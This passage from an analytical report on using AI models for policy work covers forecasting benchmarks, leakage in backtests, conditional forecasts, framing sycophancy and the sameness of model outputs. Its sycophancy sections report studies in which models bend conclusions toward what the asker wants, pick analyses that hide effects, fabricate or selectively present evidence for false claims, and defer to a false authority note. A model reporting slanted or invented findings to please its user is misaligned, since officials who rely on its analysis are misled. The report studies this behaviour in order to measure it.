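Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has raised the strongest objections to the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answering new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

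Accuracy also depends on the type of question. Half of ForecastBench's questions, such as whether an economic indicator will rise, come from data series. A program can look up how often that happened before, which suits language models well. The rest come from prediction markets and similar sites, where people put money or their reputation behind a probability. These include more one-off events, which may have no obvious data series to consult. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objected that people were citing a leaderboard that left out the market questions. At the time, superforecasters scored 80.3 on those questions and the best AI scored 75.8, on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50.

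By August, Cassi led the superforecasters on market questions by 76.6 to 75.6. But the benchmark shows every forecaster a recent market price for each of these questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, finds that copying that price would score 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price shown. None did demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

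Ordinary models forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its own set of models with and without it, and their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without, which is barely better than always answering 50 percent. The leading systems have search tools that these models lack, so they would presumably do better. But the ministry's most important questions won't have a market price, and scores on questions that have one may greatly overstate how well a model would do without it.

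Many market questions are also nearly settled by the time anyone forecasts them. About half of those on ForecastBench had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent. Forecasters can add little information on such questions.

People can sometimes beat prediction markets. On the day before the November 2026 US elections, superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 Senate races and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Those scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call, but a Republican win would have widened the gap. Sixteen races is a small sample, and the races were not independent. The superforecasters gave Democrats better odds than the market did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four, so one good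 judgement about the national mood could account for much of the difference.

Trading profit is not a good measure of forecasting skill, since it also depends on the timing and size of bets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe an experiment in which six models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost money on the Kalshi market, between 16 and 30.8 percent, but the same models' losses on Polymarket averaged only 1.1 percent.

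### When the answer leaks

Waiting for future events takes time, so developers often test a forecaster on past events and ask it to ignore what happened afterwards. In such a backtest, the model may have seen the outcome in training. A search tool can also return a page published before the question was written but updated after the event.

Even a small amount of leaked information can make a forecasting system look better than it is. A system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 in a backtest, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, notes that the system's developers found leaked information in 1.65 percent of search results. If the system only matched the superforecasters on questions without leaks, but leaks let it answer 3 percent of questions perfectly, its average score would be about 0.003 lower than theirs, which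 is the whole difference. The developers also tested the system on 64 live market questions, but acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish it from the market.

A backtest can favour a model with more recent training data even after every leaked page is removed. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, checked a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches in a backtest and found no sign that they drew on knowledge of the outcomes. But the model's training ended closer to the events than that of some competitors, so it had more knowledge of recent news and could search more precisely. This could account for part of its lead, and a ministry asking about next year would not get the same benefit.

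A September 2026 study shows how hard it is to separate forecasting from memory. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models and two small Qwen models 3,000 Polymarket questions, without web search or market prices. They treated events from 30 June 2025 onwards as unknown to the models. On these events, the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). A constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened would have scored about 0.216. The smaller Qwen model did worse than that constant forecast, and the larger one was statistically level with it.

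The date is too early for three of the Claude models. Their training ran until July 2025 or later, according to the study's list, so their training data might have included some outcomes. This doesn't seem to have helped them much, since Claude Opus 4.1, whose training ended in March 2025, had the best score. The Claude models also did slightly worse on events from 2024 and before, which their training data should have covered. Most of these markets were probably too obscure for the models to recall.

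Li and colleagues conclude that models barely beat the base rate. That conclusion is fair for models working from memory, but the base-rate forecast had the advantage of using the exact share of events that happened, which nobody could have known in advance. The study doesn't compare the models with Polymarket's prices or with people, and it doesn't let them search, as every competitive forecaster now does. Its most useful finding for the ministry may be that newer models were not reliably better. Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than Opus 4.1 overall and much worse on geopolitics (0.229 against 0.102), although only 34 questions were geopolitical.

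### Picking winners in advance

Collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answer rules out leaks. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, did this with 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They asked models which of two projects would raise more, for every pair and in both orders, for a total of $30 \times 29 = 870$ comparisons per model. They used the answers to work out each model's ranking of the projects. They also tested 346 managers and three investors with MBAs, then waited for the campaigns to close.

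The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.74 with the actual one and put about 79 percent of pairs in the right order. Correlations for the human evaluators ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the best of them got about 60 percent of pairs right, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Neither averaging several forecasters nor combining people with models beat the best model on its own.

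This is much better evidence of strategic judgement than Csaszar's earlier work with Ketkar and Kim, which measured how closely models agreed with investors. Here the models were right about something the people mostly got wrong. The models are a year or so old, so current ones might do better.

But it was one batch of 30 projects, and most of the human evaluators were general managers, not crowdfunding specialists. The task also suits a language model because backers decide largely from a project's public page, and the model gets the same kind of information. Whether a developer would withdraw its models from the UK depends more on private calculations by a few executives. Ranking is also easier than forecasting. A model can correctly predict that one project will raise more than another without estimating how likely either is to reach its goal, and the ministry needs probabilities.

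### Probabilities that contradict each other

If a model gives a testing law a 30 percent chance of passing by the end of 2027 and a 25 percent chance of passing by the end of 2028, at least one forecast must be wrong, since any law that passes by the first date has also passed by the second. AI forecasters often make mistakes like this because they answer each question separately. An official who asks only one of the questions won't see the inconsistency.

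*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a method for fixing this. For each ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecast all of them using web search. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained on earlier questions, then read the whole group of forecasts with the reasoning behind them and revised the probabilities.

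On 1,587 questions from May to July 2026, the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. Contradictions fell by 89 percent for opposites, 90 percent for sets of alternatives and 83 percent for chains.

Making the forecasts consistent was not enough to produce this gain. Moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for the full method. When a language model without special training reconciled the forecasts, it removed every contradiction but made accuracy 4 percent worse. Without the reasoning, the full method's gain shrank to 2.7 percent. Part of the gain probably came from asking the forecaster more questions, since averaging ten runs on the original question improved the score by 6.6 percent.

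A ministry can use the basic idea without training a model. It can ask an existing model for the probability that a law passes and, in a separate conversation, the probability that it fails. If the two add up to 130 percent instead of 100, neither should go into a briefing until someone has found out why.

### If licensing passes, will accidents fall?

Policy questions are usually about what will happen if the government does something. These conditional questions are harder to score, because if the government doesn't do it, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought models were still worse at this than top superforecasters, but nobody had yet measured by how much.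 Success on the standard leaderboards is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer the ministry's question.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress makes both licensing and accidents more likely. Licensing cuts the risk of a serious accident by a fifth in either case.

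| | Chance that licensing passes | Accident risk without licensing | Accident risk with licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Slow progress | 20% | 2% | 1.6% |

If licensing passes, progress is probably fast, and the overall chance of an accident is $0.8 \times 8\% + 0.2 \times 1.6\% \approx 6.7$ percent. If it doesn't pass, progress is probably slow, and the chance is $0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 3.6$ percent. Both forecasts are correct, but an official who compared them would wrongly conclude that licensing nearly doubles the risk.

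The ministry wants to know what effect licensing would have. To find out, an AI forecaster could estimate the risk separately for fast and slow progress, then do the same for other factors that affect both the law and accidents. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people but feasible for a model. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but doesn't know of any studies of how well it works. The method fails if the model leaves out an important factor.

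Researchers at the institute plan to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy computer game. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes. Good results would show that models can distinguish conditional from causal questions, but not that they can predict the effects of a testing law, because no one can run the same experiment on a country.

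Serious accidents are also rare, which makes forecasting skill very hard to measure. In the earlier example of a testing law that costs £200 million a year, the recommendation depended on whether the law cut the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent or only to 1.8 percent. Such differences barely change a Brier score. If the true risk is 2 percent, a forecaster who says 1 percent does worse than one who says 2 percent by an average of 0.0001. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 6,000 independent questions of this kind. A model could therefore be as good as any superforecaster on a public leaderboard and still be wrong by a factor of two about the risk on which the recommendation depends.

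### Forecasting AI progress

The ministry also needs to know what AI will be able to do by the time a law takes effect. Matching human experts is not much of an achievement here because, as Alexander notes, top human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated the speed of progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in September.

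One surprise proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd made a broader check in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year. They reached 94 percent by September.

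Some of the experts Alexander spoke to see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods. These misses are not independent, because someone who underestimates the general pace of AI progress will be wrong about revenue, mathematics and programming together. A dozen bad forecasts may therefore reflect one mistake. That mistake could still undermine a law, since a ministry that based its testing requirements on the superforecasters' expectations would probably have written them for weaker models than the ones it had to regulate.

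To correct for this, the ministry could check whether its recommendation would still hold if a given capability arrived two years earlier or later than the central forecast. Always choosing the most aggressive forecast would be rash, because company leaders came closest in a period of very fast growth and have an interest in predicting more of it.

Good average performance can hide errors of this kind. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

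### Questions nobody will score

The questions in the Metaculus tournaments resolve within months, but a strategy for AI governance may depend on what happens in ten years, and nobody has a comparable record for models over that period. Even a five-year record would come too late to help in choosing a model, because hardly anyone will still be using Claude Fable 5.2 when its forecasts for 2031 can be scored. Some questions never resolve, such as whether a disaster would have happened if a particular law had not passed.

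One alternative is to judge the reasoning behind a forecast. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o checked more than 55,000 written explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament for 60 features, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. A score built from these features correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. The score was better at identifying likely underperformers than the very best forecasters.

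On the forecasts that people had also rated, their ratings were less correlated with accuracy (0.07) than the model's score was (0.23). People tended to prefer longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. An official who reads a long, careful-looking forecast from a research agent could easily make the same mistake.

People wrote the explanations in this study. Looking up past frequencies takes them effort and may be a sign of diligence. A language model can do it in every answer, including the bad ones, so the same features may help much less in judging whether its forecast is good.

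## Conclusions that follow the framing of the question

When asked for a forecast or a review, a model may reach the conclusion that the wording of the question suggests or the asker seems to want. This tendency is called framing sycophancy. Checking citations won't reliably catch it, because every claim in a slanted report can be true and well sourced.

Compute thresholds, which are rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, are a good example. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The ministry might use a similar threshold to decide which models need outside testing.

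### What framing sycophancy is not

If the ministry asks for the best case for a threshold, a one-sided answer is appropriate. The same answer is a problem if the ministry asked whether thresholds work and the model gave it because the request mentioned that the minister likes them. Allen and Peterson (2026) suggest in *Intelligence Without Integrity* that a helpful model may present a finding charitably or propose other analyses, but its conclusions should not depend on what the asker hopes to find.

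A model should also change its answer when it gets new evidence. If an official adds that a developer has matched last year's best model with a tenth of the computing power, that is a good reason to doubt a fixed threshold. Adding only "I doubt that thresholds work" provides very little evidence. An opinion can still be informative, and *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) notes that following a user's correct belief may be proper updating. A fair test therefore needs users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

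A fixed political lean is a separate problem. A model that always favours regulation, or always opposes it (perhaps because its developer has a stake in the answer), will reach the same conclusion however the ministry words the question.

A model's own beliefs can have a large effect on its conclusions even when nobody hints at a preferred answer. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records were the same each time and contained a real harmful effect, but Yang labelled the exposure as either alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination. GLM-5.2 found harm in every alcohol run and in 12 percent of the vaccine runs. In 6 percent of the alcohol runs and 66 percent of the vaccine runs, Claude Opus 4.8 chose a type of analysis that hides the effect.

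Some suspicion is reasonable, because a real dataset that seemed to show that vaccines cause throat cancer would probably contain a mistake. But an official who wants to know what a particular dataset shows would not expect the answer to depend so heavily on the label.

### Three wordings of one question

Suppose an official gives a research agent one of these questions:

- Why do compute thresholds work?
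- Why do compute thresholds fail?
- How well do compute thresholds work?

The framing can first affect what the agent searches for. With the first wording, it may search for the benefits of thresholds and learn that developers can estimate computing power before training starts, that computing power roughly tracks a model's abilities, and that a threshold spares small companies. With the second, it may search for loopholes and learn that better algorithms need less computing power, that a model can become more capable after training by reasoning for longer, and that a small model can learn from a larger one's output. A sensible report would include all six points.

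Even if a search returns both kinds of document, the agent may open only the ones whose titles fit the question. The first two wordings also take something for granted. "Why do they work?" assumes that they do, so a careful answer has to question that assumption before explaining anything.

Finally, the wording of the question can affect the verdict. An agent that has read strong arguments on both sides may call thresholds "a useful tool with some limitations" under the first wording and "a blunt tool with some uses" under the second. Both phrases are defensible, but they would push the ministry in opposite directions.

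The third wording is the best of the three, but "how well" still assumes that thresholds work to some degree, and it doesn't define "work". The ministry would do better to ask how many dangerous models a given threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would catch.

### Counting reversals

A simple way to measure framing sycophancy is to ask each question twice, in separate conversations, with wordings that favour opposite answers:

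$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{\text{number of questions on which the verdict changes}}{\text{number of questions}}.$$

Suppose the ministry asks a model 20 yes/no questions about AI policy, each worded once to suggest "yes" and once to suggest "no". The model's verdict changes with the wording on 7 of them, so the reversal rate is 7/20, or 35 percent. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 57 percent. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) uses much the same calculation for models that look for badly structured code.

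Some reversals would happen even if framing had no effect. A model that says "yes" 80 percent of the time regardless of the wording will contradict itself on $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32$ percent of pairs, which is nearly the whole 35 percent. The ministry therefore needs to ask each question twice with the same wording as well. If that produces two reversals, framing probably accounts for about five of the seven. The direction of the reversals also helps distinguish framing from chance, because chance reversals should go against the wording about as often as with it.

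The reversal rate misses changes of emphasis that don't change the verdict. A low rate also doesn't mean that a model is right, since a model with a strong fixed bias could score zero.

### Questions with a false premise

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested how models respond when a question assumes something false. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and wrote five requests for each. The mildest was a neutral question. The next two expressed tentative and then firm belief in the claim, and the last two asked or demanded that the model write an article supporting it.

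The models included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When set to reason in text before answering, the models tested failed to challenge an average of 26 to 42 percent of the false claims across the five requests, and 37 to 70 percent for the most demanding request. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percent.

The two writing requests make these figures hard to interpret, because a model that writes a supportive article is partly following instructions. Still, a model can refuse to write a false article or correct the claim first. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two open models had supported false claims. In 43 percent of them, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it, and in about 12 percent it made evidence up. In 57 percent, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning, which an official who reads only the finished answer might never see.

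In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of a question's wording from the social pressure to agree with a user. They wrote 54,756 questions about 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and robotics, and gave them to nine open models. By their standard, a model passes a case only if it answers every version correctly. Models could have high average accuracy and still pass almost no cases, but the standard is very harsh, since one wrong answer among dozens of versions fails the whole case.

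Difficult questions seem to make the problem worse. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) finds that the 14 models it covers adopted users' opinions most readily on the hardest questions, where those opinions also raised the models' confidence more. Many questions in AI governance are hard, and few have an answer that a model could have memorized.

### Where a search agent loses the evidence

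An agent that can search may discover that the user is wrong. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded where in that process agents fail. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and events so that the agents could not rely on memory. They then asked each question with and without a wrong guess from the user, who said they were unsure and asked the agent to check.

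This table shows how many percentage points the wrong guess lowered three rates: how often the agent answered correctly, how often its searches returned a document supporting the right answer, and how often it opened such a document. A negative number means the rate rose.

| Model | Correct answers | Found opposing evidence | Opened opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
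| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed at the search step. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually opened it and still gave more wrong answers. The changes for the last three Claude models were too small to distinguish from chance.

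Reading more opposing documents doesn't always make a model more accurate. When Xiao and Yu told MiniMax M2.5 to look for evidence against its leading answer, it opened such documents more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The same instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points.

The search tool may exaggerate the failures of the GPT-5.6 models. It matched keywords, so an agent that searched for the user's guess got documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu also can't tell whether a model gave a wrong answer to please the user, which would be sycophancy, or because it treated the guess as useful information.

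In another experiment, Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of two search results so that the document supporting the wrong answer came first. Claude Opus 5 then chose the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. Agents could make only three searches or page visits, which partly explains why they relied on the first result. When the researchers put the evidence directly in the prompt, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. A loaded question could still mislead a model that resists a user's opinion, if it leads the model to use search terms that rank one side's documents first.

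Strong evidence doesn't always prevent a wrong verdict either. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges, which are models that use tools to check other agents' work. Adding a false note from a supposed authority overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the note had no bearing on the correct verdict and the judge had collected decisive evidence. Some judges reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, while others invented support for it or stopped looking once they found something that agreed with it. A ministry could have the same effect by telling an agent that the ministry's lawyers have already looked into the matter.

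### When the asker wants a particular result

Allen and Peterson's experiment is the most direct test of whether a model's analysis changes to suit the asker. They created data on prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. In these data, the mergers had raised prices by an average of 4.17 percent across all departments by the end of the period. The researchers asked 14 models to "determine" whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to "show that" they do, or to "show that" they do not.

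They ran most of the models 30 times with each wording, and repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops. The models that were most accurate with the neutral wording tended to change their estimates most when asked to show that prices had not risen. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects with that wording.

"Show that" is close to an instruction to argue one side, so some of this effect may come from the models following instructions. But the models changed their estimates and sometimes their methods, which goes beyond presenting a result favourably. An official who received only the number would not know it came from a one-sided analysis.

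Allen and Peterson's summary measure divides the change in each department by the model's neutral estimate. Three of the six departments had no real price rise, so a very accurate model's neutral estimates for them would be near zero, and the ratio could become unstable. But the estimates themselves show much the same pattern, so the finding does not depend on the ratio.

Checking only the method might not solve the problem. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts with different assigned personas studied the same data. Excluding runs that broke methodological rules narrowed the differences between the personas' conclusions but did not remove them.

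### Opinions about policy

The hospital merger experiment was about statistics, though its subject matters to competition regulators. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used actual policy questions in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 dilemmas, 90 of them about technology, with left- and right-leaning positions from US politics, and paired each dilemma with a short factual news item. Thirteen models commented on the news items, with or without being given a user's opinion. Three language models judged the responses, but two of these judges were also among the thirteen models tested.

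When the user stated an opinion, the share of responses that ignored the trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18 to 38 percent. The share that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9 to 28 percent.

Models also reacted to a description of the user's political type alone. In that case, the share that ignored trade-offs was 30 percent, and the share with one-sided omissions was 20 percent. The models that responded most to a stated opinion often responded least to identity. Kimi-K2.5 moved away from users' stated opinions but strongly followed the politics it inferred from a description. Keeping opinions out of a prompt may therefore not be enough if the prompt says who is asking.

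The task was to write a short opinion on a news item, which is easier to slant than a cited review. The judges' ratings also correlated only moderately with people's (0.63 on 100 responses). I would trust the direction of the changes more than their exact size.

### Whether newer models are better

Newer models show no clear general improvement. In Allen and Peterson's study, they were more accurate but changed their estimates more under pressure. In Xiao and Yu's later results, Anthropic's larger models did better, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did badly. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 42 points when a user guessed wrongly, but it was the steadiest of the four agents in Yang's experiments, usually applying the same analytical rule whatever the data were supposed to be about.

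These results are compatible because resisting a user's guess and resisting one's own expectations are different skills. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other. None of these experiments provides a usable result on framing for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so a ministry that uses one of these models has to measure the model's reversal rate on the kind of question the ministry asks.

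### Why training produces it

The usual explanation is that people like to hear that they are right. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that AI assistants adapted their answers to users' stated views across several kinds of writing task. They traced part of this to training that rewards answers people prefer. The models they tested are now long out of date, but developers still use this kind of training.

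In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will choose. If $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rewards it gives two answers, it predicts that people will prefer $a$ with probability

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 percent of the time. The agreeable answer then gets a reward higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. Training that fully optimizes this reward multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the developer keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise about sevenfold, and a model that agreed half the time will agree about 88 percent of the time. These numbers are hypothetical, but a slight preference among raters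 can become a strong habit in a model in this way.

Reward is only part of the cause. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 saved versions of 30 open models from different stages of training. They wrote a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then added a user reply that either disagreed or was neutral. Most of the models already tended to yield to disagreement before the final stages of training, which include the reward for preferred answers. Those stages strengthened the tendency in some models and weakened it in others.

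In OLMo-3 7B, the extra probability of dropping a verdict when the user disagreed rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after the developers added text containing instructions and responses to its training data. A model can apparently learn to agree with users by imitating text, so removing the reward for agreement would probably not eliminate the problem.

The final stages of training mattered more for *which* questions a model yielded on. Two models built from the same base often yielded on different questions, even when their average rates were similar. A ministry therefore can't rely on tests of a closely related model.

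### Human analysts have clients too

A consultant who wants another contract also has a reason to find what the ministry hopes for. People's own opinions can also affect their findings. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes research teams that studied the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state. Anti-immigration researchers tended to conclude that immigration reduces support, and pro-immigration researchers tended to conclude the opposite. Allen and Peterson describe another study in which 29 teams got widely varying results from one dataset, but the teams' prior beliefs did not explain the variation.

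Neither study measured pressure from a client, so they can't show whether models are more sycophantic than consultants. Some professions have rules against giving in to such pressure. US intelligence standards, for instance, require objectivity and independence from political considerations. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* raises the question of how to verify that a language model meets those standards.

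Human analysts have biases too, so models shouldn't be compared with an imaginary neutral analyst. A model is also easier to test than a person, because a ministry can ask it the same question with opposite wordings without the first answer affecting the second. But a human analyst can tell the minister that the question is loaded, and colleagues who know the analyst's views can allow for them. If a department puts a loaded question into a standard prompt and hundreds of officials reuse it, their reports may all lean the same way.

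## Conclusions that are too alike

Officials who word their questions neutrally may still get reports that lean the same way, because they all use the same few models. Homogenization, the loss of variety in ideas or conclusions when many people use the same or similar models, can happen at three levels. One model can repeat itself, so that an official who asks ten times for ways to organize outside testing gets nearly the same list each time. Different models can give similar answers, in which case consulting a second company's model adds little. And a whole field can converge, for example if the ministry, the think tanks that advise it and the developers that lobby it all work out their positions with the same tools.

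### When agreement is a good sign

Models should give the same answer when the evidence supports only one. Any competent analyst will report the same compute threshold from the EU's AI Act, for example, and more varied answers would just include more mistakes. Agreement is a problem when the models would have agreed whatever the evidence was.

The ministry can test this by describing two countries to a model, one with several frontier developers and plenty of qualified testers, and the other with neither. A model that recommends the same testing law for both, for the same reasons, is probably repeating a standard answer. Researchers can also take questions with known answers and check whether two models give the same wrong ones, since competence explains matching right answers. Where nobody knows the answer, it helps to trace the sources, because five reports that all rely on one developer's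 account of its own tests amount to one piece of evidence.

### How alike the outputs are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) published the best-known measurements of how similar models' responses are in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. The study covers more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. The researchers used software to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists using a similarity score that is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. When a single model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

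Randomly paired responses to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues call this comparison a reference for the scale, and it makes the other figures look more alarming than they should, because two essays on one subject naturally resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline in the original study's data by comparing responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

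The two teams also disagree about what the convergence looks like. In the original study's most famous example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and a chart of the results showed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each response compared time to. Of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, 90 percent compared time to a river, only 3 percent compared it to weaving, and the rest were spread across many rare comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

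A long tail is better for the ministry than two clusters, because it means a model can produce unusual ideas, even if it seldom does. Some rewordings of the request, such as telling the model to work out what most models would write and then do something else, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48 to about 35 percent. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

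Neither study shows that models' answers vary less than people's. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Writing metaphors is also very different from policy research, where variety in factual claims matters more. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured that variety in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, using 27 models and 155 topics. Nearly all the models produced a less diverse set of claims than a basic web search did. Newer models tended to produce more diverse claims, larger models produced less diverse ones, and giving models documents to draw on increased diversity. The last result suggests that a research agent is safer than a chatbot working from memory, as long as the agent's searches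 don't keep returning the same few pages.

### The same advice for everyone

A study of business advice is closer to what the ministry wants from a model. Researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona gave seven models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, workplace dilemmas with two possible answers. For example, a company might have to choose between long-term and short-term growth, or between using technology to replace workers and to assist them. The researchers ran 15,000 simulations and summarized the results in *Harvard Business Review*.

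Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the models usually chose the same option, typically the one that sounded more modern. Their choices should have varied if they were responding to each company's circumstances. In many cases the preference remained when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons. The researchers called this "trendslop".

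The researchers were right to vary the facts and check whether the advice changed. But their results can't show that the advice was bad, because the dilemmas had no correct answers, and long-term growth may well be the better choice for most companies. Rogelberg also mentions no comparison with human consultants, and the researchers themselves liken the models to a junior consultant who repeats what is popular. Forcing a choice between two options also exaggerates uniformity, because a model that slightly prefers one option will look just as rigid as a model that strongly prefers it.

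AI governance has its own fashionable phrases. A report could recommend a "risk-based, adaptive, multi-stakeholder" framework to almost any country, so the ministry learns very little from that advice about what to do in the UK.

### Why ten opinions can count as fewer than two

An official who gets the same recommendation from ten models will probably feel more confident than after asking one. How much more confident the official should be depends on whether the models' errors are independent.

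Suppose $n$ models each estimate the same quantity. Their errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

With independent errors, it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of models. The $n$ correlated models are therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

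independent ones. For ten models with an error correlation of 0.6, this is $10/6.4 \approx 1.6$. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$.

| Error correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
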